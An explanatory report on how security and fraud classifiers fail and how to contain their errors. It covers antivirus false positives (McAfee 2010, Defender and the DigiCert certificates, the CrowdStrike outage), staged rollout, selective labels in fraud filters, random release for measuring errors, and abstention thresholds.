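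The detection also matched a healthy copy of svchost.exe, the Windows program that runs many background services, including some that networking depends on. On computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3, McAfee's software blocked or quarantined the file. Newton (2010) passed on Microsoft's alert the same day in *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*. According to the alert, the computer could shut down, crash to a blue screen, or keep running without a network connection. Many machines restarted repeatedly.

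Companies distributed McAfee's updates through a central tool called ePolicyOrchestrator. According to *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* (Bruneau, 2010), the tool appeared to have spread the bad update faster, and it could not undo the damage because the broken machines were no longer on the network. Someone had to go to each computer, start it in Safe Mode, copy in a small file that suppressed the detection, restore svchost.exe if it was missing, and restart. One administrator sent out the suppression file through a start-up script, but only to machines that still had svchost.exe. So many customers were looking for help that McAfee's support site slowed down and at times failed.

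McAfee estimated that the update harmed under 1% of its business customers. The damage was uneven because an organisation tends to run the same version of Windows on all its machines. Dark Reading's *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout* quotes the security expert Lucas Lundgren, who counted 17,000 disabled machines at one Swedish telephone company and 10,000 more in local government. Prince adds that several emergency rooms in Rhode Island turned away patients who had no serious injuries.

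Two accounts explain how the error got through testing. In a notice to customers, McAfee admitted that it had not tested Service Pack 3 with version 8.7 of its business product. 404 Tech Support's *Follow-up* (2010), written by a customer after a question session with a McAfee engineer, traces the gap to an employee who had altered the test environment to match a defence customer's, a change nobody had reversed. The accounts are consistent if the altered environment lacked this common combination. The engineer also conceded that McAfee had no quick way to withdraw a bad update, since it had already copied the file to many servers.

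### Defender and the DigiCert certificates

Sixteen years later, Microsoft Defender removed two root certificates from Windows. A root certificate identifies an organisation that Windows trusts to vouch for others. To check the certificate of a website or signed program, Windows follows a chain of signatures up to a root on its trusted list. If that root is missing, the check can fail for every certificate that depends on it.

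The trouble began with a real attack on DigiCert, a company that issues certificates. In April 2026 an attacker obtained codes that produced 60 certificates for signing software, and some of these were used to sign malware. According to iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups*, the attacker apparently got in by sending a DigiCert employee a ZIP archive disguised as a customer's screenshot. DigiCert revoked the 60 certificates.

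Microsoft responded by adding a detection for malicious certificates, but it was too broad, according to Underhill (2026) in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*. After an update on 30 April, Defender reported a trojan called Cerdigent in two legitimate root certificates that had nothing to do with the attack. A notice from Azerbaijan's computer emergency team, *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert Root Certificates as malware*, identifies them as DigiCert Assured ID Root CA and DigiCert Trusted Root G4, and warns of disruption to checks on encrypted web connections and signed software.

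Microsoft fixed the fault with another update, version 1.449.430.0, which narrowed the detection and restored the certificates. On 4 May, Hanspal (2026) told DigiCert's customers in the statement *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware* that they only had to keep Defender up to date. However, Notebookcheck reports that administrators who restricted updates had to check for the certificates by hand, and that some users still saw the alert on a later version. Neither DigiCert's statement nor the accounts in iTnews and by Underhill give the number of affected machines, so the size of the incident remains unknown.

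The fault was probably in a hand-written rule rather than a learned model, because Microsoft attributed it to "alert logic" and the detection was a targeted response to one known attack. The detection's full name also suggests this, but more weakly. Defender's machine-learning detections typically end in "!ml", according to a forum reply in *Question behavior same malware*, and this one ended in "!dha". But Microsoft's *Malware naming* describes such endings only as internal indicators. text/plain's *Security Software False Positives*, by a Microsoft employee who works on Defender, lists threat information "scoped too broadly" as a known cause of false positives, which vendors correct by narrowing the detection.

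McAfee's researchers also wrote their detection by hand, so neither incident involved a learned classifier failing on something new. Both are still relevant to learned classifiers, because a verdict spreads the same way however it was reached. If a model on a central server labels a file malicious and every machine acts on that label, or if a vendor sends the same new model to every machine, one error spreads as widely as a bad rule would.

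### From a wrong verdict to a broken network

The faster a faulty update is distributed, the more machines act on it before anyone notices. McAfee's central tool had a feature that woke every computer and pushed out an update as soon as the company's server received it. 404 Tech Support observes that whether this helps or harms depends on the quality of the update, and suggests that many offices on the American west coast escaped because the update came out before their working day began.

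The damage to each machine depends mostly on what else relies on the removed item, which a threat score doesn't measure. Quarantining a DVD player's software stops its owner from watching a film, while quarantining svchost.exe can make the whole computer unusable. Even a correct verdict can cause this kind of damage. In April 2026 Microsoft blocked old versions of a driver with a serious security flaw, and several companies' backup programs, which relied on the driver, could no longer open their own backups, according to the same iTnews article.

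A false positive lasts longer when it stops computers from receiving the correction. In November 2025, Defender raised false alarms about activity in svchost.exe, the same program that McAfee had wrongly flagged. York University's *Microsoft Defender False Positive Detections on PowerShell and svchost* describes repeated notifications and webcams that may have stopped working. The computers stayed online, however, and most could receive Microsoft's correction automatically. The DigiCert error could also be corrected automatically because Defender could still fetch updates. An updater that relied on one of the missing root certificates to verify its downloads might have rejected the file needed to restore them.

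People add to the damage when they believe the alarm. Underhill describes organisations that treated the Cerdigent alerts as live infections and rebuilt entire systems, which no update could reverse. Their reaction was reasonable because DigiCert had been attacked that month, which made a warning about its certificates plausible.

People can also overcorrect. After the McAfee update, Amrit Williams, a former director of engineering at the company, advised customers to exclude svchost.exe from scanning until they had installed the fix. This was sensible for a day or two. But the virus McAfee was trying to detect attacks critical Windows programs, so if an administrator forgot to remove the exclusion, the virus could infect svchost.exe undetected.

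### Verdicts that vendors copy

A false positive can also spread from one security product to another. VirusTotal, a website that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines, shares the results with the companies that make those engines. In 2009 a German computer magazine created a clean file, asked the antivirus company Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded the file to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 engines flagged it.

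Kaspersky repeated the test on a larger scale and described it in Securelist's *On the way to better testing*. Its staff made 20 harmless files, added false detections for ten of them, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal several times. After ten days, up to 14 other companies' products flagged the ten files.

Kaspersky accepted that some of these verdicts probably came from the other products' own aggressive rules. The ten files without a false detection could have shown how many, but the post gives no results for them. WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky, Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), from the rival company ESET, adds that several vendors flagged only one or two of the files and that one only called them suspicious. It also reports that at least two products apparently went on to flag a "hello world" program built with the same compiler and settings. If so, the false verdicts had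 spread beyond the original files to another program built the same way.

Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, found something similar with a different method. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company had sent a testing laboratory slightly modified clean files and said openly that they were harmless. Seven products flagged them at once, and half of all products did within a week. The first seven had no malicious label from Dr.Web to copy, so their verdicts must have been honest errors, but the later ones look like imitation.

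Larger studies support the suspicion of copying. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) summarises one in which researchers rescanned 14,000 malware samples every day for more than a year. They compared when engines changed their verdicts, found five closely correlated groups of engines, and concluded that copying was widespread. Timing alone can't prove that one company took a verdict from another, because both may use the same outside blacklist. *ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025) adds that engines can also agree because some companies license their engine to others and some products have the same owner.

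Because the products' verdicts are correlated, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose one file in a thousand is malicious, and each product flags 90% of malicious files and 1% of harmless ones. One alarm raises the chance that a file is malicious to 8%. A second, independent alarm raises it to 89%. If the second product copies the first, the chance stays at 8%, no matter how many other products also copy it. *ClarAVy*, a tool that combines antivirus results into a single label, therefore counts matching answers from related products as one vote.

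In a reply to KrebsOnSecurity, a reader called Robert defended copying. He pointed out that more than 100,000 new samples appear every day, too many for any company to analyse, so firms that divide the work catch more malware than firms that each repeat it. This is a good reason to exchange verdicts, but not to block files on them without checking. ESET made the same distinction in its post, arguing that each company should validate what it receives. Kaspersky put more of the blame on product tests. If a magazine tests products on a million unverified files, a product that correctly passes a harmless file loses marks for missing what the others flagged. Unless a company records where a borrowed verdict came from, it may also train its next model on that verdict.

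### Known-good files and protected lists

One safeguard is to run each new detection against a large library of harmless files before release, but a clean result gives less assurance than it seems to. If a detection flags none of n randomly chosen harmless files, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. With a million files, that limit is three in a million, which is low enough for most purposes. But it applies only if the library resembles the files on customers' machines, and no library can include software that hasn't been written yet. Sharov admitted to KrebsOnSecurity that Dr.Web could never gather all the clean files in the world, and that programs it had never seen before were a frequent source of false positives.

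A test environment can also lack common configurations. Windows XP Service Pack 3 was established and common in 2010, but McAfee's tests did not cover it. A company should therefore check that its test environment still covers the main combinations of product and operating system. After the failure, McAfee planned three rounds of tests, in its main laboratory, a second laboratory and its own IT department. It also offered to test updates on copies of customers' standard computers, which would cover software that customers had written for themselves.

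A simpler safeguard is a protected list of items that no automatic detection may remove, whatever their score. McAfee planned one for critical system files. Such lists seem to work well for popular programs. *False Alarm Test March 2018* (2018), by the independent testing laboratory AV-Comparatives, reports that false alarms on files with hundreds of thousands of users are rarer in its tests because vendors usually either exempt such files or fix the error very fast.

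Deciding exactly what to protect is hard. A list that exempts any file named svchost.exe would also exempt a copy infected by a virus, so the list has to identify the genuine file by its fingerprint or its publisher's signature. The fingerprint changes whenever a Windows update alters the file. A list of files would also have done little in November 2025, when Defender flagged activity inside svchost.exe rather than the file itself.

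Protection for trusted certificates can't be permanent, because some later need to be removed. In October 2026 Microsoft (2026) had to respond to the compromise of signing keys at another certificate company, eMudhra, and iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reports that Microsoft withdrew its trust in eMudhra. Blocking all removals of trusted certificates would have prevented the DigiCert error but also obstructed this correct decision. A better rule is to let a person remove a protected item but not let software do so by itself. This is practical for certificates of this kind because they are few and important enough to justify a person's attention.

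### Release to a small group first

Staged release limits the damage from errors that get through testing. The company sends an update to a small share of machines, often called a ring, watches them, and moves on to a larger ring only if nothing goes wrong. With a million machines and a first ring of 1%, an error that breaks every machine it reaches breaks 10,000 machines instead of a million, provided the company notices before it updates the next ring.

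That condition matters more than the size of the ring. If N is the number of machines, r the share in the first ring and s the probability that the company notices the fault before going further, then:

expected damage = r × N + (1 − s) × (1 − r) × N

Suppose a wrong verdict first reaches a test ring of 1% of a million machines, with a 90% chance of being noticed before it spreads to the rest. On average, it will affect 10,000 + 99,000 = 109,000 machines. Halving the ring lowers this only to 104,500, while raising the chance of noticing to 95% lowers it to 59,500.

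The best-documented argument for staging comes from a faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed Windows on 19 July 2024. The incident was not a false positive, because the crash occurred before the update's new attack-recognition patterns could classify anything. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the patterns required a comparison with a 21st input value, but the software supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing value. Testing had not revealed the mismatch, partly because the test patterns accepted anything in the 21st position. Four earlier updates of the same type had worked because their patterns also accepted anything there.

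CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that the update put more than 8 million Windows systems into a cycle of restarts in those 78 minutes. The withdrawal spared only machines that had not yet received the update, and CrowdStrike reported about 99% of its Windows installations back online only on 29 July.

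CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software in stages, first to its own computers and then to those of volunteers. It had not done the same for pattern updates, which it designed for "operational speed". If it had sent the faulty update to 1% of the 8 million machines first, about 80,000 would have crashed, so quickly that the company could hardly have missed it. CrowdStrike now releases pattern updates in stages too, with a waiting period after each. It says the stages should catch faults including crashes and sudden rises in false positives.

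The outage is good evidence that staging would contain an immediate and general failure, but weaker evidence that it would contain false positives, which can be much harder to notice. Suppose a detection wrongly removes a program that is on one machine in 100,000. A random first ring of 10,000 machines has only about a 10% chance of containing a copy. Staging therefore mainly misses errors that affect few machines, in this case ten in a million, but these errors matter to the small software firms whose customers use those machines. The first ring is also seldom random. If it consists of the vendor's staff and volunteers, it may contain no old hospital computers, which would repeat McAfee's testing gap.

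Customers can also set up their own ring. An administrator who commented on Bruneau's post in 2010 was already sending McAfee's updates to an evaluation group before releasing them to everyone else, and wrote that the "model has served us well".

### Caps and automatic stops

A cap limits how many automatic actions a system may take in an hour. The table again uses the example of a million machines and an error that would break each of them. It compares a first ring of 1% of the machines, which lasts a full day, with a cap of 1,000 removals an hour across all machines.

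| Design | Machines broken if staff stop the error after 2 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once, no cap | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% first, no cap | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Everyone at once, with the cap | 2,000 | 24,000 |
| 1% first, with the cap | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The cap helps most when staff react quickly, and the ring helps most when they react slowly. These figures are calculations, not field results. McAfee's remedies, as 404 Tech Support recorded them, did not include an hourly cap, and neither did CrowdStrike's. One practical obstacle to a cap is that a laptop that quarantines a file by itself has no count of how many others have done the same. Machines would have to check with a central server first, at least before they remove something important.

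A cap can also block a correct response. If ransomware reaches 50,000 machines in an hour, a cap of 1,000 removals an hour leaves 49,000 undefended. One solution is to cap only the removal of files that have been on many machines for a long time, because a sudden wave of such removals is much more likely to result from an error than from an attack. On the morning of McAfee's update, svchost.exe had been on its customers' computers for years, whereas a new strain of ransomware may be a few hours old.

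An automatic stop suspends a new detection when the number of blocks jumps. Suppose a ring of 10,000 machines normally produces 100 blocks an hour, and the system suspends any new detection that causes 500 blocks. If the detection is wrong about a file on every machine, and the machines scan that file at an even pace over an hour, the stop takes effect after three minutes, with 500 machines broken instead of 10,000. The system should suspend only the detection that caused the jump, since an attacker could otherwise set off false alarms to switch off the whole defence.

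A monitoring system has to treat missing reports as a warning, as well as counting blocks, because an error can stop the affected machines from reporting. Computers in McAfee's restart cycle, for example, had no network connection over which to send an alert. The system also has to check each ring separately. CrowdStrike notes that the number of its installations online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so a chart of the whole customer base would look normal even if every machine in a 1% ring crashed.

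### The cost of waiting

This caution gives attackers time. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) describes the opposite approach, in which servers classify a suspicious file immediately. Holding back each verdict for an afternoon would lose most of the benefit. Peter Schlampp, an executive at another security company, called the delivery of new detections a "battle against time" even while discussing McAfee's failure with Dark Reading.

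Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how often updates fail and how many machines each failure breaks. 404 Tech Support could recall one such disaster in about four years of almost daily McAfee updates, or roughly one in 1,400. If a failure broke all of a million machines, the average loss would be about 700 machines per update. Delaying every update by four hours would then do more good than harm if each update would have prevented fewer than about 180 infections an hour. If a failure broke only 1% of the machines, that threshold would fall to about two infections an hour, and many updates would be worth sending immediately. The calculation treats a crashed computer and an infected one as equally bad, but ransomware victims may lose their files for good, which is a reason to send updates sooner.

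Customers who delay updates themselves lose the protection if everyone else waits just as long. 404 Tech Support recorded the option of installing updates late to "let somebody else suffer", but its author asked, "What happens if everybody delays?" If every customer waits four hours, a bad update reaches all of them at once, four hours later. A ring organised by the vendor avoids this because some machines always go first.

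Vendors can release different kinds of verdicts at different speeds. A verdict on a single new file, like the one that stopped Bad Rabbit, can go to every machine immediately, because few people have a legitimate copy and even a 15-minute delay creates more victims. A broad rule that matches things already on millions of machines can do far more harm if it is wrong. The rule that removed DigiCert's roots was of this kind. DigiCert had already revoked the 60 misused certificates, so limiting the rule to a small group of machines for the first few hours would probably have done little harm.

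## Why can a system that blocks fraud fail to see its own mistakes?

A company learns whether a payment was honest by letting it through and waiting to see whether anyone disputes it. If a fraud filter blocks the payment, the company usually never finds out. Companies therefore learn about much of the fraud they let through but few of the honest payments they block, and a filter retrained on its own past decisions can repeat an error or make it worse. The best remedy is to let through a small random share of suspicious payments, which costs money because some are fraudulent.

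### Labels come from payments that went through

Stripe's filter predicts whether a cardholder will later dispute a payment as fraud and trigger a chargeback, which is a forced refund from the shop. Manapat's 2018 talk about work at Stripe, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, explained that the training data labeled payments with a chargeback as fraud and all others as legitimate. Cardholders can take two months to notice a theft, so Stripe ignored the most recent 60 days. For a model that went live at the end of December, Stripe used payments from January through September for training and October's for testing.

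Filters for bank transfers depend on reports from victims, which can arrive sooner. Victims in Thailand take about 20 hours on average to file a report, according to a central bank official quoted in Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025).

Neither source produces a label for a payment that never happened. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, described the same gap in American bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. The recorded outcomes depend on earlier decisions, so they aren't a random sample of all cases. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that this gap occurs wherever an organisation screens people in or out.

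If a filter blocks 10,000 payments, the payment records alone can't show how many were honest, and the number could be anything from zero to 10,000. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only a range for such quantities in general, but an exact answer under two further assumptions. The first is that cases with the same recorded details turn out alike on average, whether or not anyone observes the outcome. The second is that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. A filter that decides on recorded details alone automatically meets the first condition, but a fixed threshold violates the second, because a payment that scores above it has no chance of going through. Statisticians often correct a skewed sample by giving more weight to under-represented cases, but they can't do this for a group with no cases in the sample. De-Arteaga,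 Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, also warn that standard corrections often fail here, even when the decision-maker had no hidden information.

Lakkaraju and colleagues addressed this problem for judges with a method they called contraction. Suppose one judge releases 90% of defendants and another releases 80%, and the court assigns cases to them roughly at random. A researcher takes the defendants the lenient judge released, lets a model detain the riskiest until 80% of the original group remain free, and compares the record of those still free with that of the strict judge's defendants. The method needs a lenient judge, and a filter that applies one threshold to everyone has no equivalent. Shops can choose different settings, but their customers differ too.

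### Two rounds of retraining

Suppose a bank launches a new kind of virtual card, and 1,000 payments made with it reach a fraud filter each month. Ten are fraudulent. The filter has never processed payments from this kind of card, and it blocks 600 of them almost regardless of whether they are legitimate. Of the 400 it allows, four turn out to be fraudulent.

The company now retrains the filter and, to avoid wasting data, labels every blocked payment as fraud. The training data contain 604 supposed frauds among 1,000 payments, a rate of 60%. If the filter estimates fraud risk from the card alone and blocks anything above 50%, it blocks all 1,000 payments the next month. The company labels those as fraud too, so after the second retraining the filter estimates the card's fraud rate at 100%, although the true rate has been 1% throughout.

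Leaving blocked payments out of the training data is safer. The first retraining would then use only the 400 allowed payments, which have a fraud rate of 1%, and the filter would correct itself. But this approach works worst for the errors the filter makes with the most confidence, because few or none of those payments get through. If the filter had blocked all 1,000 from the start, the company would have no examples of the new card, and the retrained filter would have to estimate the risk from similar payments, as the old one did. If five payments got through and one was fraudulent, the apparent fraud rate would be 20%.

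Blocking also removes good examples of fraud from the training data. When Stripe retrained its model after a year of blocking, with the same features, algorithm and amount of data, the new model did much worse in tests and then in live use. The old model had been blocking suspicious payments, so the new one had to learn from what was left. Manapat accepted that fraudsters adapt, but thought the drop was too large for that to explain.

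*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) replayed nine weeks of payments from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Language models rated the risk of each payment from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as a block. In one version, the model also received written lessons, updated weekly, that summarised past outcomes. The lessons raised the share of payments blocked from 6% to 15% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 9% to 41% with GPT-5.4. Both models caught more fraud, but their precision fell by 12 and 13 percentage points respectively. Selective labels may not be the whole reason, since Tan and colleagues attribute the rise in blocking to lessons that were too broad.

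Tan and colleagues' design accepts a new rule only if past outcomes support it. With Sonnet, it raised precision by about five points while blocking almost the same share of payments. It still has no outcomes for blocked payments, so the test for releasing some that scored 4 uses the outcomes of payments that scored 3 and went through. They validated this substitute on their data, but a new kind of legitimate payment that always scores 4 would have no counterpart among those that scored 3. They also note that each new blocking rule prevents the system from collecting evidence about the payments it matches. The system doesn't retire a rule on thin evidence, so an outdated rule could stay in force because it blocks every payment it matches.

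### Letting some suspicious payments through

Stripe's first remedy was to give every payment the filter would have blocked a 5% chance of going through anyway. In *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, another talk about Stripe's filter, Senthil Nathan lists this kind of measurement as one of the three main machine-learning problems in building the filter.

Suppose 10,000 payments score above the threshold and the company releases 500 of them at random. Two months later, cardholders have disputed 150, and the other 350 appear to have been honest. Each released payment stands for 20, because its chance of release was one in 20. In general, if p is a payment's chance of release:

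estimated honest payments above the threshold = sum of (1 ÷ p) over released payments that prove honest = 350 × 20 = 7,000

The filter's precision is therefore about 30%. Since 350 of the 7,000 honest customers got through, it turned away about 6,650. The uncertainty depends mainly on the number of payments released:

standard error of the honest share = √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.02

The 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, from 66% to 74%, or between 6,600 and 7,400 honest payments. Halving that range would take four times as many releases and let through about 600 frauds instead of 150.

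The same weights correct the training data. In the virtual card example, if the filter would block all 1,000 payments in a month, about 50 now go through anyway, and nearly all prove honest. Each counts 20 times in the next training run, so the new model has good evidence that the card is safe. The company can also use the weighted records to test other thresholds and any number of candidate models without deploying them.

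Releasing a uniform 5% is wasteful, because a payment that barely crosses the threshold is much less certain to be fraud than one with the highest possible score. Manapat recommended releasing more of the less certain payments. In one of the talk's examples, a payment that scores 55 has a 30% chance of release and one that scores 65 has a 20% chance, while at a score of 100 the chance might be one in 10,000. If a payment with that last score is released, it counts 10,000 times in the estimates of precision and recall (the share of all fraud that the filter catches). Stripe's running estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day window.

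Releases also have to be independent of each other, but fraudsters retry. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being released, a thief who tries a stolen card ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one payment through. Manapat solved this by making one random decision for the whole checkout session.

Random release is weakest for rare kinds of payment, including new ones. If 40 of the 10,000 payments come from a new and entirely honest source, the company will release about two of them and has a 13% chance of releasing none. An overall estimate that 70% of the payments are honest could be accurate and still fail to reveal a group that the filter always gets wrong.

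Theoretical work supports the general approach. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) examines insurers, who face the reverse problem because they learn the truth only about claims they investigate. An insurer that always investigates the claims its model rates highest may never learn to recognise other kinds of fraud. The paper recommends choosing claims at random, with high-scoring ones more likely to be picked but none excluded. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021) finds that, in a simplified setting, the best policy is to accept more cases at first and become stricter as outcomes accumulate. Many companies would find that hard to adopt for a new filter because it would let in the most fraud at the beginning.

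### What the measurement costs

Suppose each fraud costs a shop €100 and each honest sale earns it €20. The 150 frauds let through cost €15,000 and the 350 honest sales bring in €7,000, so the measurement costs €8,000. Manapat suggested setting a budget for this, for example $10,000 a month of deliberately accepted fraud.

At those prices, the shop should keep its filter even though 70% of the blocks are wrong. Releasing all 10,000 payments would cost €300,000 in fraud and earn €140,000. Blocking pays as long as more than one in six blocked payments is fraudulent. This calculation leaves out the harm to the 6,650 honest customers, so a filter can make financial sense for the shop and still be unfair to most of the people it blocks.

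Chargebacks also take about 60 days to arrive, so the estimate describes the filter's performance two months ago. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past evidence can't establish the current error rate without some assumption about how fast that rate changes. The payments the filter blocked today could all be fraudulent or all be honest, and the company's records up to now would look the same either way.

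Deng's proposal is to state the assumption openly and let the filter act alone only if:

upper limit of the measured error + (assumed change per day × average age of the evidence) ≤ permitted error

For example, a company might allow up to 20% of blocks to be wrong. Random checks put the error rate at no more than 14%, but that evidence is 60 days old on average. If the company assumes that the rate grows by at most 0.1 percentage points a day, it adds 6 points and reaches 20%, which is still within the limit. With evidence 70 days old, the total would be 21%, and analysts would have to decide those payments.

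Deng tested this by simulating the random checks on three public financial datasets. Under the assumption of no change over time, the rule let software decide between 67% and 84% of cases. Too few checks delayed automation, while too many used up the analyst time it was supposed to save.

All of this depends on the company being able to tolerate each individual error. It usually can with card fraud, because the loss is limited and somebody can refund it. Suppose instead that one of 10,000 blocked items would cause a disaster. Releasing 5% of them at random means a 5% chance of letting it through, and after 14 such rounds the disaster has probably happened. A company can label suspicious files more safely by running them on an isolated machine, as Microsoft did with Bad Rabbit. A bank can't test a transfer this way, because the money either reaches the recipient or doesn't. It could release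 only small transfers, but then it would learn nothing about the filter's errors on large ones, where a scam can take someone's savings.

### What customers, chargebacks and complaints reveal

Companies that don't release payments at random have to rely on other evidence, which is cheaper but has larger gaps.

| Source of correction | Errors it reveals | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the customer | Blocked payments that the customer confirms | Customers who don't reply; scams that the victim believes are genuine |
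| Chargebacks | Fraud that the filter allowed | All wrongful blocks; fraud that nobody reports |
| Complaints | Wrongful blocks that someone took the trouble to challenge | Customers who give up or pay another way |
| Random release | Wrongful blocks of common kinds | Wrongful blocks of rare kinds or of items too dangerous to release |

Asking the customer is the fastest of these. If a bank texts a customer about a declined payment and the customer replies that it was genuine, the bank has a label within minutes. But the bank can't ask about a payment that a shop's filter blocked before it reached the bank. The answer is also unreliable when a criminal has persuaded the customer to pay, because a victim who still believes the story will confirm the payment, and the bank will record the fraud as genuine. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) describes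 this kind of manipulation as a growing problem.

Chargebacks both overcount and undercount fraud. Some customers dispute payments they made. PYMNTS's *False Claims Take a Bigger Share of Fraud Dollars* (2026) reports a survey in which false claims made up 4.5% of fraud by value, about twice the share of a year earlier. Unless a company spots the false claim, it trains its filter on a genuine purchase labelled as fraud. Other customers never report a real theft. In the Central Bank of Ireland's *New Central Bank research reveals one in three Irish adults have experienced fraud*, 38% of people affected by fraud said they had never reported it.

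Unreported fraud can distort the estimate even when payments are released at random. If 38% of the frauds among the 500 released payments had gone unreported, the 150 disputes would represent about 242 frauds. The estimate of honest payments above the threshold would then fall from 7,000 to about 5,200, a much larger change than the sampling error. The true effect for cards is probably smaller, because the Irish figure covers many kinds of fraud and cardholders can get their money back by reporting theft.

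Complaints are one of the few direct sources of evidence for wrongful blocks. Manapat gave the example of a shop whose known good customers couldn't pay. But complaints aren't enough to work out how often wrongful blocks happen, since nobody knows how many people were blocked and said nothing, and fraudsters can complain too.

### How often honest customers are stopped

Official statistics on payment fraud count fraudulent payments but not the honest ones that fraud filters decline. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank put fraud at about 0.002% of the value of payments in the European Economic Area in 2024. In Ireland, about one payment in 10,000 was fraudulent in 2025, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026).

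Precision is likely to be low when fraud is this rare. The earlier example of malicious files had the same base rate, and precision there was 9%. But the Irish figure probably leaves out fraud that filters stopped, so the real base rate and precision are likely to be higher.

In October 2025, the research firm Javelin surveyed 5,000 consumers, and 20% said they'd had a card payment declined for suspected fraud in the previous 12 months, according to American Banker's *Payment fraud continues to vex consumers and banks*. Of those, 70% thought such declines were necessary. The 20% figure is not a false-positive rate, because the survey counted people rather than payments, relied on memory, and may have included declines that stopped real attempts at theft.

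The figures for frozen accounts are also hard to interpret. In September 2025, Thai authorities were freezing every account that stolen money had passed through, including those of shopkeepers who had only sold something to a customer paying with it. The freezes were based on traced money, not necessarily on a classifier's score, but errors are hard to count for the same reason. The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* reports that more than 1,300 people asked a government centre to unfreeze their accounts. Only 300 supplied the details it needed, and it unlocked about 10% of those accounts, or roughly 30. An official said the rest behaved like mule accounts, which criminals use to pass on stolen money.

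The Bank of Thailand gave a different explanation for a similar figure. Of 100 complaints to a hotline, 11 led to an account being unfrozen at once, and Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing to ease impact* quotes the bank as blaming "verification limitations" for the low number. If the bank is right, a success rate of one in ten partly reflects how fast officials could check the complaints, and some of the other accounts may have belonged to innocent people. Neither figure includes people who never asked for their accounts to be unfrozen.

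Published figures from South Korea and India measure the volume of fraud complaints and blocked payments, but they don't separate honest customers from criminals. In South Korea, eight banks received 49,012 requests to suspend accounts linked to fraud in 2024, up from 33,395 in 2021, according to financial supervisor data reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Just Make a Quick Transfer* (2025). NDTV reports that by June 2026 India's government had shared 3.2 million suspected mule accounts with banks and other institutions, which had declined payments worth about 257 billion rupees.

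Ombudsmen and central banks do record complaints, but in categories too broad to show how many account blocks were mistaken. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* lists 32,900 British complaints about current accounts in 2025/26. The service upheld 30% of complaints across all products, but that rate can't be applied to frozen accounts. The National Bank of Ukraine's annual review of consumer protection, *Захист прав споживачів фінансових послуг*, records 2,409 written complaints about blocked and seized accounts in 2025, more than about any other banking subject. That count combines every reason for a block or seizure.

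India may soon produce better records of false positives. The Free Press Journal's *Bank Account Flagged Over Cyber Fraud, Will All Your Money Be Frozen?* (2026) describes draft rules that would require banks to monitor transfers with AI and give customers 20 days to prove that a flagged transfer was legitimate. The number of cases in which customers succeed would be a minimum count of false positives. It would exclude honest customers who didn't answer in time, because banks would refer them to the police along with real money mules.

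## When should a classifier decline to decide?

A classifier should decline to decide, or abstain, when its best guess has a higher expected loss than a review. Abstention works well on items that resemble both threats and harmless items. It works much less well on items from a category that was not in the classifier's training data, because its uncertainty estimates are often wrong for those items.

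### The cheapest of three choices

Suppose a shop loses 50 when it blocks an honest payment, 200 when it lets a fraud through and 5 when a person reviews a payment. Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, and assume for now that the reviewer is always right. The expected costs are:

block: 50 × (1 − p)
allow: 200 × p
review: 5

Suppose a review costs a shop 5, allowing a fraudulent payment costs 200 and blocking a legitimate one costs 50. If p is the probability that a payment is fraudulent, review is cheaper than allowing it when 5 < 200p, or p > 0.025, and cheaper than blocking it when 5 < 50 × (1 − p), or p < 0.90. The shop should therefore allow payments below 0.025, block those above 0.90 and review the rest. A payment with an even chance of being fraudulent costs an average of 25 to block and 100 to allow, compared with 5 to review. Without a reviewer, the shop should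 block a payment when 50 × (1 − p) < 200p, or p > 0.20.

This is a version of Chow's rule (*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow, 1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states the rule for any set of costs: a classifier should decline if even its best guess has a higher expected cost than declining. If R is the cost of a review, the review band here runs from R ÷ 200 to 1 − R ÷ 50, so it narrows as R rises.

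| Cost of a review | Allow below | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

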